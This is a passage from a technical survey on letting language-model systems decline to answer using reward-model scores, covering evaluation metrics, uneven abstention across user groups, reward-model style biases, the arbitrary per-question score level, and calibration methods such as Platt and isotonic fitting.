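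AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks good answers above bad ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. In the first table, the good answer scores higher in 16 of the 21 pairs of a good and a bad answer, so AUROC is 0.76, compared with 0.5 for a random score.

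*Operadic consistency* (2026) notes that AUROC does not depend on how accurate the system is before it declines anything. AUROC is therefore a poor guide for choosing between systems. Suppose one system gets nine of ten answers right but ranks its one wrong answer fifth. Its AUROC is 0.44, worse than chance. Another gets only five right but ranks all five above its wrong answers, for a perfect AUROC of 1. At 80% coverage, the first system's selective accuracy is 88% and the second's is 63%. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve does depend on accuracy before declining. *Operadic consistency* points out that a random ranking gets an area equal to the system's average accuracy, so a system with 90% accuracy can reach 0.9 with a useless score.

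Comparing two scores by AUROC is safer when both rank the same answers. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two systems of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. Menick and colleagues' comparison of reward scores with likelihoods meets the equal-accuracy condition. But if the curves cross, the areas under them can rank the systems differently. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, a modified likelihood score had a better prediction-rejection ratio than the plain one on all ten test splits, while the differences in AUROC were small and went in both directions. The ratio was computed only for rejection rates up to 30% or 50%, which is closer to how a deployed system would behave. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*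 (2025) mentions reports that including rejection rates above 50% distorts the measure.

Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the easiest measure to explain to an operator, but it can be very unstable. In the first table, the highest coverage with at least 85% accuracy is 70%. With a target of 90%, coverage falls to 30% because the fourth-ranked answer is bad. If raters had accepted that answer, coverage would have stayed at 70%. A system that ranks answers well can also miss the risk its operator asked for, so *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also reports how far the risk on test questions is from the target, averaged over a range of targets.

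### Easy questions and partly right answers

A system can reach zero selective risk by declining everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this trivial and study how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. They assume that some rule in a known set classifies every input correctly. The system keeps all the rules that fit its training examples and answers only when they agree. The correct rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer must be right. If the set of rules is finite, the share of inputs the system has to decline shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but if the set is infinite, the system must in some cases decline everything. Their best method does not use a threshold on a confidence score, and its guarantee would not carry over to GopherCite because nobody can list a set of rules that is sure to include a perfect one for that system.

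A system can raise its accuracy by answering only easy questions. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are easy, and the system gets 98% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. Declining all the hard questions raises its selective accuracy from 69% to 98% and lowers its coverage from 100% to 50%. Neither figure shows which questions it declined, and those may be the ones people find hardest to answer themselves.

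The calculation can take this into account by giving a good answer a value v that depends on the question. The system should answer when p exceeds c / (v + c). With c at 3 and v at 1, the cut-off is 75% and the hard questions stay unanswered. If a good answer to a hard question is worth 5, the cut-off falls to 37.5%, and the system should answer the hard questions even though its accuracy on them is 40%. An operator may well resist this conclusion, since 30 of the 50 answers would be wrong. It holds only if a wrong answer to a hard question does no more harm than a wrong answer to an easy one, but people are often less able to spot an error on a hard subject.

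A long answer can be partly right, but GopherCite's measure requires the evidence to support the whole answer, so an explanation with four sound statements and one unsupported one counts as bad. Declining to give it withholds four sound statements to stop one unsupported one. If a sound statement is worth 1, an unsupported one −c, and declining 0, then answering is better than declining whenever c is below 4.

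El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition allows partial credit, since the loss can be any number from 0 to 1. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* also uses a continuous quality score for selective prediction instead of a right-or-wrong label. But an average loss doesn't show how the errors are spread across answers. Five answers that each contain one false statement in five have an average loss of 0.2, and so does a set of four flawless answers and one that is entirely false. A threshold could remove the entirely false answer and bring the loss to zero, but declining any of the five partly false answers would leave the average unchanged. A loss of 0.2 is also far too low for an answer whose one false statement concerns the dose of a medicine.

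### Uneven coverage across groups

A threshold that works well on average can make the system decline far more often for some users than for others. Suppose one group of users asks 80 of 100 questions and another asks 20, and the system attempts 80% of the first group's questions but only 30% of the second's. Overall coverage is 70%. If 90% of the answers shown are good in both groups, the system looks fair by selective accuracy, even though it declines to answer 70% of the second group's questions.

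Accuracy on the answered examples can also diverge between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five datasets of images and text. They grouped the examples by the correct label and by a feature that often, but not always, goes with it. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the feature was whether a negation word was present. When the classifier declined half of all examples, accuracy on the rest rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

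On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs sorted by hair color, declining more examples lowered the worst group's accuracy. The classifier had learned to predict hair color from gender, and where that failed it was often confidently wrong, so raising the threshold removed uncertain predictions but kept the confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that makes the same number of right and wrong predictions but spreads them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse for the worst group, so the harm is greater than lower accuracy in that group would explain.

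These classifiers used their own confidence, so the figures don't apply directly to a reward model, though the mechanism might. A reward model can learn shortcuts from its training comparisons. If an unsupported answer on some subject has the style that raters usually prefer, it may pass the threshold while a plainer, better answer does not.

Evidence on whether other kinds of system abstain unevenly is mixed. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) found high abstention rates in some languages with little training data, though the systems it studied labeled photographs of people rather than answering questions. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and LLaMA gave career advice equally readily to people of different identities but that the quality of the interaction differed, so equal coverage is not enough to show equal treatment.

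These gaps are hard to measure when there are few answers. In the example of 100 users' questions, the second group receives only six answers, so one more bad answer would lower its selective accuracy by 17 points. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem. The models mostly abstained on ambiguous questions, so gaps between groups were close to zero and provided little evidence about fairness. A useful test would measure coverage and selective accuracy separately for each group, with enough questions from each.

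A lower threshold for the second group would raise its coverage, but the extra answers would have the lowest scores, so its users would see more mistakes. Jones and colleagues instead trained classifiers to reach similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, and declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy in all groups. The method requires group labels for the training data, which developers often don't have.

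## What a reward score measures

A system that declines whenever the reward score falls below 1.0 treats the score as a measure of how good an answer is. Developers train the reward model on something narrower, which is predicting which of two answers a rater would choose. Using its score as a global threshold relies on three premises:

- The score tracks what raters prefer.
- What raters prefer tracks the quality of the answers.
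- Scores for different questions are comparable.

Reranking doesn't need the third premise, but a global threshold does.

### Scores and raters' preferences

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training, and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer raters chose. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 76% to 78% on three datasets, two of assistant conversations and one of summaries. It also says that human raters often agree less than 77% of the time on these tasks. So the reward models predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater would.

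The remaining errors matter more if they consistently favor one kind of answer than if they are random, because answers of that kind then pass the threshold more easily than they should. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors involving five features of machine-written text: length, structure (formatting as a list), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

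For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to have more of that feature. In their example, a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The language model then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then checked which version each of four reward models scored higher. These models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference data.

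The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists about as much, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Disagreement averaged 39.4% over all five features. The pairs differed mainly in one feature, whereas in ordinary pairs differences in content would often outweigh style, so these figures don't mean that reward models do this badly in general.

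The preference for jargon may have started as a small imbalance in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training comparisons and found that when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can reduce its training loss by learning such a pattern, even if the raters chose the answer for another reason that often accompanies jargon. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the related risk that, if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, the comparisons may teach a preference for a format but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

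More training can correct part of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training comparisons in which the rejected answer had been given the unwanted feature, and disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy, where the reward models had not overvalued the feature before this training. All the tests used single questions in English and machine-made rewrites, which may not resemble natural variation in answers.

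For a system that can decline, style matters most near the threshold. Suppose that jargon adds 0.3 to a score and the threshold is 1.0. If an answer scores 0.8 in plain words, the system says "I don't know" instead, while the same answer in technical language scores 1.1 and reaches the user. An answer that scores 2.1 passes either way. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the reward models preferred each version. That rate doesn't show how far the scores moved, so an operator can't use it to work out how many decisions would change.

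Even harmless differences in wording can change a score. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" and gave "Rome" the highest score. "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" scored lower, though they are also correct. If the threshold fell between those scores, the system would answer if it had sampled "Rome" and decline if it had sampled only the longer versions. Reranking reduces this problem because a system that samples many candidates is more likely to include one whose wording scores well.

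### Well-supported answers that are false

A reward model could predict its raters perfectly and still give high scores to false answers, because raters can prefer an answer that isn't true. GopherCite's raters judged whether a quotation supported the claim, and Menick and colleagues tested how far this differs from truth with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters first saw each GopherCite answer with its quotation and judged whether it was supported and plausible (S&P). In a separate evaluation, raters saw the same answers without the quotations, next to suggested correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, and judged whether each was truthful and whether it was informative. An answer is truthful if it fits the literal truth about the real world, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises.

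The table compares GopherCite, choosing the best of 16 candidates, with the original Gopher, which gave no quotations.

| System | S&P | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | no figure | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible (S&P), but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. At least 37% of all the answers were therefore S&P but not both truthful and informative. A threshold that showed every S&P answer and withheld the rest would be perfect by GopherCite's own measure, but at most 38% of the answers it showed would be truthful and informative.

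When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible. A reward model trained on such judgments should score these answers highly, so a threshold that removes only low-scoring answers should keep them. Raising the threshold far enough to remove "wings" would also remove the true answers that scored no higher.

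The rating instructions told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they happened to know it was false. Menick and colleagues say that the training data didn't cover slogans, satire or fiction, and that raters' comments suggest the raters could tell the claims weren't true. Clearer instructions and more examples of this kind might therefore reduce the gap.

Requiring a quotation causes a problem that better instructions would not solve. If the search finds no page that says Red Bull can't make wings grow, the generator has nothing to quote for a true answer. GopherCite did better when asked what percentage of the brain people use. It correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the popular belief that people use only a tenth. Without such an article, a true answer would have weak evidence and probably score low, while a false answer with a good quotation scores high,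 so raising the threshold would remove the true answer first.

The same difficulty affects some ordinary facts. Menick and colleagues mention the claim that no US president was an AI researcher. Supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations. A quotation can also be accurate but misleading, for example if it reports one study and omits several that failed to replicate it.

TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit false answers, so false answers are probably much rarer among the S&P answers to typical questions. The figures also come from a system that answered every question. About 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful but not informative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's, which is consistent with GopherCite's training to always give a direct answer. A threshold could turn false answers into abstentions, but only if they had low scores, as some probably would. When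 asked what the lines on a palm mean, GopherCite quoted a joke and called the user "a heartless pig", and raters found that answer neither supported nor plausible.

### The missing zero point

Suppose now that the score tracks preferences and the preferences track quality. A global threshold can still go wrong, because the pairwise loss leaves the level of each question's scores open. Take any reward model r and add a number b(x) to the score of every answer to question x. The number can be different for each question:

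r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)

In the difference between two scores for the same question, b(x) cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + b(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + b(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The two reward models predict the same preferences and have the same loss on every comparison, however large the dataset. Using their scores to decide when to answer can still lead to opposite decisions. In the made-up example below, model B scores every answer to the first question 1.5 points lower than model A does, and every answer to the second question 1 point higher.

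| Question | Candidate answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often has Lake Placid hosted the Winter Olympics? | Twice, in 1932 and 1980. | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| | Three times. | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| How many people watched the 1932 opening ceremony? | About 4,000 people. | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| | More than 10,000 people. | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Both models predict that 92% of raters would choose "Twice" over "Three times", and that 73% would choose "About 4,000" over "More than 10,000". With a threshold of 1.0, a system that uses model A says how often the village has hosted the Games and declines to estimate the crowd. A system that uses model B declines the first question, which it can answer correctly, and guesses the size of the crowd.

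Even if raters ranked more answers to each question, the reward scores for that question would still be determined only up to an added constant. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) describes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer rankings. In this model, the items' strengths are determined only up to a common positive factor. A reward score is the logarithm of a strength, so multiplying all the strengths for one question by the same factor adds the same constant to each of its scores.

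Enough comparisons between answers to different questions would put the scores for all the questions on one scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons. If a rater judged that "Twice, in 1932 and 1980" answers its question better than "About 4,000 people" answers another, the loss would depend on the difference between the two questions' values of b(x). The paper also argues that these comparisons can produce more reliable labels, because answers to different questions tend to be further apart in quality than answers to the same one. That assumes raters can make these judgments sensibly, which may be hard when one answer is about sport and the other about tax law.

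### Ranks within a question

One way to avoid the undetermined zero point is to keep only the order of the answers to each question. Balashankar and colleagues tried this for reinforcement learning. They first examined how scores relate to ranks in a reward model trained on comparisons of helpful answers, by sampling 100 answers to each of ten random questions and plotting every answer's score against its rank among the 100. If scores and ranks carried the same information, the points for each question would lie on a straight line. For most questions they clearly deviated from it, by amounts that varied between questions.

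The same score can put an answer near the top of the sampled answers for one question and in the middle for another. Balashankar and colleagues call this miscalibration, but it isn't necessarily a fault in a system that declines to answer when scores are low. If almost every sampled answer to an easy question is good, a good answer should have a high score and an ordinary rank. The plot covers only ten questions and one reward model, so it can't show whether score or rank is the better guide to quality.

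For training, Balashankar and colleagues replace the score with the share of sampled answers that an answer beats:

C(x, y) = share of sampled answers z to question x with r(x, z) < r(x, y), counting ties as half

Adding b(x) to all the scores for a question leaves this share unchanged, and so does any other transformation that keeps their order. This suits reinforcement learning, where success is often measured by the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answer beats one from the starting model. If the sampled answers come from the starting model, C(x, y) is the chance that answer y wins, and its average over the trained model's answers is the win rate. Every question also contributes on the same scale from 0 to 1, even if the raw scores are much more spread out for some questions than for others. For systems that also rerank their answers, the method improved win rates over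 other training methods by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries.

Ranking answers to the same question against each other doesn't show whether even the best one is good, which is the information needed for abstention. For every question, the ranks of the sampled answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of four new samples from the same model has an expected rank of 0.8, and the best of 64 has an expected rank of about 0.98, whether all the answers are right or all are wrong. A system that used a rank threshold would decline some questions by chance and couldn't identify the ones the model answers badly.

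### Why a global threshold can still work

GopherCite's threshold separated better answers from worse ones across questions, so its scores must have been at least partly comparable from one question to another. Newer experiments suggest that this is common. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled the answers to all the prompts and, for each model, kept the 30% with the highest scores. The average rating of the kept answers was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for answers kept at random.

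To remove each prompt's general level from the reward scores, the researchers then had two other language models write twelve answers to the prompt, and subtracted the average score of these answers from the scores of the original answers. The order of the answers to each prompt stayed the same, but the quality of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. The new selections included more answers to the prompts whose answers people had rated worst, and fewer to those whose answers they had rated best. A system that used the adjusted scores to decide when to decline would attempt more of the questions it answers badly.

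Three of the six reward models were trained only on pairwise comparisons, so their training loss didn't determine the score level for each prompt. They lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as the three trained on ratings of single answers. Their score levels therefore contained useful information that the training loss didn't require.

The likely explanation is that one network scores every question. If it has learned to reward a quotation that contains the answer, it will probably do so whether the question is about goats or tax law. It would have to learn something extra to give each question its own arbitrary b(x), and training does nothing to encourage that. This is a conjecture, because the experiment shows that the levels were useful but not how the networks came to have them. Memorized ratings can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three networks, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM,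 had not trained on HelpSteer and still lost 0.15 points.

There is better evidence that training on single answers helps. Suppose raters give two answers 3 points and 1 point, and a reward model scores them 4 and 2. The pairwise loss treats the scores 4 and 2 the same as 3 and 1. A loss based on the squared difference between score and rating doesn't, because it has two parts:

average squared error = error within the question + (average score − average rating)²

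In this example, both scores are too high by the same amount, so the error within the question is 0, but the error in the question's overall level is 1. Training on ratings therefore pushes the level of the scores for each question toward the level of people's ratings.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the second part of the loss is what helps. They trained otherwise identical small reward models with the correct average rating for each prompt, with the averages shuffled among prompts, or without the second part. They ran each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts. For the larger of two model sizes, selections made by the version with correct averages were rated 0.11 points higher than those made with shuffled averages and 0.12 points higher than those made without the second part, and they were rated higher in every run. But the version without the second part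 ordered answers to the same prompt more accurately, getting 76.1% of pairs right compared with 75.3%. A developer who chose a reward model by pairwise accuracy, the usual test, would therefore have picked the one that was worse at selecting across questions.

These experiments resemble abstention but select answers differently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the best 30% of all answers, so one prompt could contribute several answers and another none. A system that can decline to answer checks only the best candidate for each question.

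The S&P labels in GopherCite's training may have helped in a similar way, but this is a conjecture. If the network has separate outputs for the reward score and the S&P prediction, as seems likely, adding b(x) to the reward score would leave both parts of the loss unchanged. The S&P labels could then affect the level of the reward score only through the weights that the two outputs share.

Rho and Lee propose an outside option that lets annotators reject every answer, which would set the level directly. They mention that annotators of the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could already mark both answers to a question as invalid. Its developers used these labels only to clean the data and removed those examples, although the labels contain the information needed to set a threshold. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on users' reactions in real conversations and places all answers on one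 scale. It reports that this model separates answers users liked from ones they disliked, across different questions, better than conventional reward models do. The advantage didn't show on HelpSteer in tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, where the model's selection averaged 3.24, within the range of the other six models.

All these scores are still far from fully comparable across prompts. For each of the six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the best selection possible without reordering the answers to any prompt. About 90% of the gap between the actual selection and a perfect one came from taking too many answers from some prompts and too few from others, and about 10% came from misordering answers to the same prompt. A perfect selection is an unrealistic standard, because only one person rated each answer and some of those ratings are surely noise. But the comparison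 suggests that the scores are weak mainly at comparing answers to different prompts, which a global threshold depends on.

The scores also depend more on the question than human ratings do. On HelpSteer, differences between questions accounted for 26% of the variation in human ratings but 45% to 65% of the variation in the scores of 18 models. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, they accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings but 34% to 64% of the variation in the scores of the six main reward models. The differences in scores between questions must therefore come partly from something other than the quality of the answers, such as the question's topic.

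An operator can test a threshold on human-rated answers that the reward model has not seen, without explaining why the scores are comparable. Menick and colleagues did this for GopherCite, one dataset at a time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the share of answers a threshold keeps can depend heavily on the choice of questions. They set a threshold for each of six reward models so that it kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. On the other half, the same thresholds kept between 26% and 35% for five of the six models. On HelpSteer2, they kept between 46% and 60%.

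## Calibrating reward scores and setting a threshold

An operator who wants a system to attempt 70% of questions can set the threshold without rating any answers. The operator runs the system on a sample of typical questions, sorts the answers by score and puts the threshold just above the lowest 30%. But if the goal is to keep bad answers below 10% of those shown, or to answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%, the operator needs rated answers to learn how scores relate to quality.

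### Rankings and probabilities

A score is calibrated if it is a probability that an answer is good and it matches the actual share of good answers, so that of the answers scored 0.8, 80% are good. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well the score ranks good answers above bad ones. A score can have either property without the other.

If three answers have reward scores of 2.4, 1.1 and −0.7, the sigmoid function turns these into probabilities of 92%, 75% and 33%. Doubling the scores first gives 99%, 90% and 20%. At most one of these sets of probabilities can be calibrated, but both rank the answers in the same order. At any given coverage, the system therefore attempts the same questions and makes the same mistakes with either set. Any transformation that always keeps a higher score above a lower one likewise leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

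Suppose that 72% of a system's answers are good and that it gives every answer a 72% probability of being good. The system is perfectly calibrated but has no way to choose which questions to decline. It answers every question if the threshold is 70% and none if the threshold is 75%.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) relied on this distinction when they added abstention to image classifiers. People often read a classifier's outputs as probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1, and some researchers had objected to this reading. Geifman and El-Yaniv replied that abstention only needs a coherent ranking.

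Calibration matters when the threshold is a probability, as in the rule that a system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) tested a threshold on uncalibrated probabilities. They asked two language models whether their own answers to TriviaQA questions were true, and used the probability each model gave to "true" as its confidence. To keep bad answers below 10%, the system showed only answers with at least 90% confidence. This would work with calibrated probabilities, because answers that each have at least a 90% chance of being good include at most 10% bad ones on average. But the share of bad answers exceeded the target because the models were overconfident.

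### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by their stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of answers that are good, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share good − average stated probability|

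In this made-up example, a system has given probabilities to 100 answers.

| Average stated probability | Answers | Good | Share good | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 40% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 15 points | 3 points |

The ECE is 8 percentage points, or 0.08. The system is overconfident about its best answers and underconfident about its worst. These errors nearly cancel over all 100 answers, so the average stated probability is 74% and 72 answers are good. Comparing only those two figures would make the system look almost perfectly calibrated. An operator who showed only the top 50 answers would expect 5 bad ones and get 10.

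ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and it can hide errors that cancel out within a bin. Thies and colleagues give the example of a 30% rain forecast, where it rains on 20% of the days with that forecast in one season and 40% in another. If both seasons have the same number of such days, the forecasts look perfect on average but are wrong in each season. Similarly, a stated probability of 80% could correspond to an actual probability of 90% for short factual questions and 70% for requests for an explanation. If the two types of request are equally common, ECE could be zero, but a system with a 75% threshold would still show the explanations, even though their actual probability is below the threshold.

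### The better of two answers and a good answer

Researchers use "calibration" for two different properties of a reward model. For comparisons, it means, for example, that raters choose answer A in 73% of the pairs where the model gives A a 73% chance of beating answer B. For single answers, it means that 73% of the answers to which the model gives a 73% chance of being good are good.

A threshold needs scores that are calibrated for single answers, but ordinary training aims to calibrate comparisons between pairs of answers. In the Lake Placid example, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer "About 4,000 people" to "More than 10,000 people". That prediction could be right even if both figures are wrong. The pairwise loss also doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for each question, so applications such as safety gating need another layer to convert reward scores into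 calibrated probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found early evidence that reward models' pairwise predictions are well calibrated overall. They trained reward models on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, grouped the predictions into ten bins by confidence, and checked how often people had chosen the summary that the model favored. Larger models and those trained on more data were better calibrated.

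The same reward models agreed with the raters on only 61% to 65% of the Reddit test pairs. Accuracy this low is compatible with good calibration, because a model that is right 62% of the time is calibrated if its confidence is usually no higher than that.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Gleave and Irving also tested whether disagreement among copies of the reward model identifies its unreliable predictions. They gave each copy a new, randomly initialized last layer and trained it on a different random half of the comparisons.

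For this, they needed the true probability that raters would prefer one summary to the other, which can't be determined from a single human choice. They used a reward model trained on all the human data in place of the raters, drew simulated choices from its predictions, and trained the copies on some of these. They then computed how far the copies' combined prediction was from the correct probability for each pair. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and this error was about 0.25 with three copies and peaked at 0.36 with 42. At a correlation of 0.36, disagreement explains about 13% of the variation in error.

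Disagreement also didn't help in choosing which comparisons to pay people for. When Gleave and Irving used it to choose 4,096 comparisons, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen ones. They tested only on summaries, and their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so larger reward models for question answering might behave differently.

Disagreement among copies is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which more information could remove, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain. Irving explained the difference on AXRP with a coin toss. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%, and nothing you could practically learn would change that. Once the coin has landed in a closed hand, the chance is still 50% for anyone who hasn't looked, but they could find out the result by looking.

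A reward model may predict an even split between two answers because raters' tastes are evenly divided or because it has learned too little about the subject. In Gleave and Irving's study, the predictions were calibrated for the two kinds of uncertainty combined, but using several copies of the reward model failed to separate them.

As Irving noted, a system that must answer or decline at once doesn't need this separation. The expected value of showing an answer depends only on the probability p that it is good. Suppose a bad answer does three times as much harm as a good one does good, and two answers each have a 60% chance of being good. The first is uncertain because raters disagree about whether such answers are acceptable, and the second because it depends on a date the system hasn't checked. Showing either is worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the system should decline both.

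If the system can search again before it decides, the search might settle the date, but it would not resolve the raters' disagreement. Suppose it does settle the date. The system would then answer if the date is right, which happens 60% of the time, and decline otherwise. This is worth 0.6 on average, minus a penalty for the extra search.

### Measurements from 2026

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each question comes with four answers, one of them correct. They converted the four scores into chances of being the best answer, using the Plackett–Luce model:

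chance that answer i is best = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

The formula in their appendix divides the scores by the total, which makes no sense for negative scores, so they presumably exponentiated them first. The four Lake Placid candidates score 0.4, −0.6, −1.1 and −1.6, which gives chances of 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%.

Thies and colleagues evaluated reward models from the benchmark's leaderboard that were trained on pairwise comparisons, and found that well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The link was strongest for questions about safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. They suggest that a small slip in the latter tasks can make the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker indicator of correctness.

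This measurement still compares answers, so the 58% for "About 4,000 people" is only the chance that it is the best of the four candidates. In RewardBench 2, one of the four answers is always correct, but a deployed system may sample four wrong ones. A reward model that gave all four answers 25% would also have an ECE of zero, since exactly a quarter of the answers are correct.

*WildReward* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76% for choosing between two answers. It first uses half of a benchmark's pairs to fit a curve that converts the gap between the two scores into the chance that the choice is right, then measures the error on the other half. The 2.76% therefore applies to the fitted curve, and the raw scores could be much further off.

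For single answers, the best recent evidence is in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). Its reward model assigns a probability to each quality rating, with ratings grouped for this test into bad, normal and good. On the original RewardBench, a 32-billion-parameter version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.6%, compared with 26.7% for the baseline language model. Additional fine-tuning lowered the ECE to 5.2% and raised accuracy from 81% to 91%. GPT-4o and people verified the labels, so the figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4o.

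### Turning scores into probabilities

An operator can calibrate an ordinary reward model after training. Using held-out answers that humans have labeled good or bad, the operator fits a curve that converts a score into the probability that an answer is good.

Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, uses a stretched and shifted sigmoid function:

probability good = σ(a × score + b)

It chooses the a and b that make the observed labels most likely. Isotonic fitting assumes only that the probability of a good answer never falls as the score rises. It starts with the observed share of good answers at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower share than the score before it, isotonic fitting pools the neighboring scores and gives them a common value.

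The table shows both applied to 200 made-up answers, 40 at each of five scores. The sigmoid column gives the results if the operator skips the fitting and sets a to 1 and b to 0.

| Reward score | Good, of 40 | Share good | Sigmoid of raw score | Logistic fit | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 20% | 27% | 24% | 20% |
| 0 | 18 | 45% | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 26 | 65% | 73% | 57% | 63% |
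| 2 | 24 | 60% | 88% | 73% | 63% |
| 3 | 36 | 90% | 95% | 85% | 90% |

The logistic fit has a = 0.72 and b = −0.42. If a bad answer again does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the system should answer only when the probability that the answer is good exceeds 75%. The unfitted sigmoid reaches 75% at a score of 1.1, so the system would show the answers that score 2. Only 60% of those are good, and each does an average net harm of 0.6 points. The logistic fit reaches 75% at a score of 2.1, so the system would show only the answers that score 3. The isotonic fit leads to the same decision.

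The two fits disagree by ten points about answers that score 2. With 40 answers, the observed 60% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the dip below 65% may well be chance. The logistic fit smooths out the dip and has only two parameters, so it needs little data, but it will be wrong if the true curve has a different shape. The isotonic fit can follow any rising curve but also follows more of the noise. Its ECE in the table is 1 point, compared with 7 for the logistic fit and 11 for the unfitted sigmoid. This comparison favors the isotonic fit because its values come directly from the shares they are compared with, so a fair test needs answers that weren't used for fitting.

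A logistic fit with a positive slope a keeps the answers in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. The isotonic fit gives some answers equal values, here those with scores 1 and 2, so a threshold can no longer separate them.

A single curve also can't correct for scores that are too high on one kind of question and too low on another. Giving each kind of question its own value of b could. It would also change how answers to different kinds of question rank against each other, which might improve the risk-coverage curve. Gui and colleagues fit a logistic regression to many features of an answer, including how similar it is to 19 other sampled answers. A reward score could be another feature.

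The curve depends on which language model writes the answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which score a chain of reasoning step by step and estimate its chance of reaching the correct answer. The uncalibrated scores were consistently too high, and more so for weaker language models and harder problems. The scores were not adjusted for which model would finish the solution. Calibration brought the average error close to zero across models and datasets.

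### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

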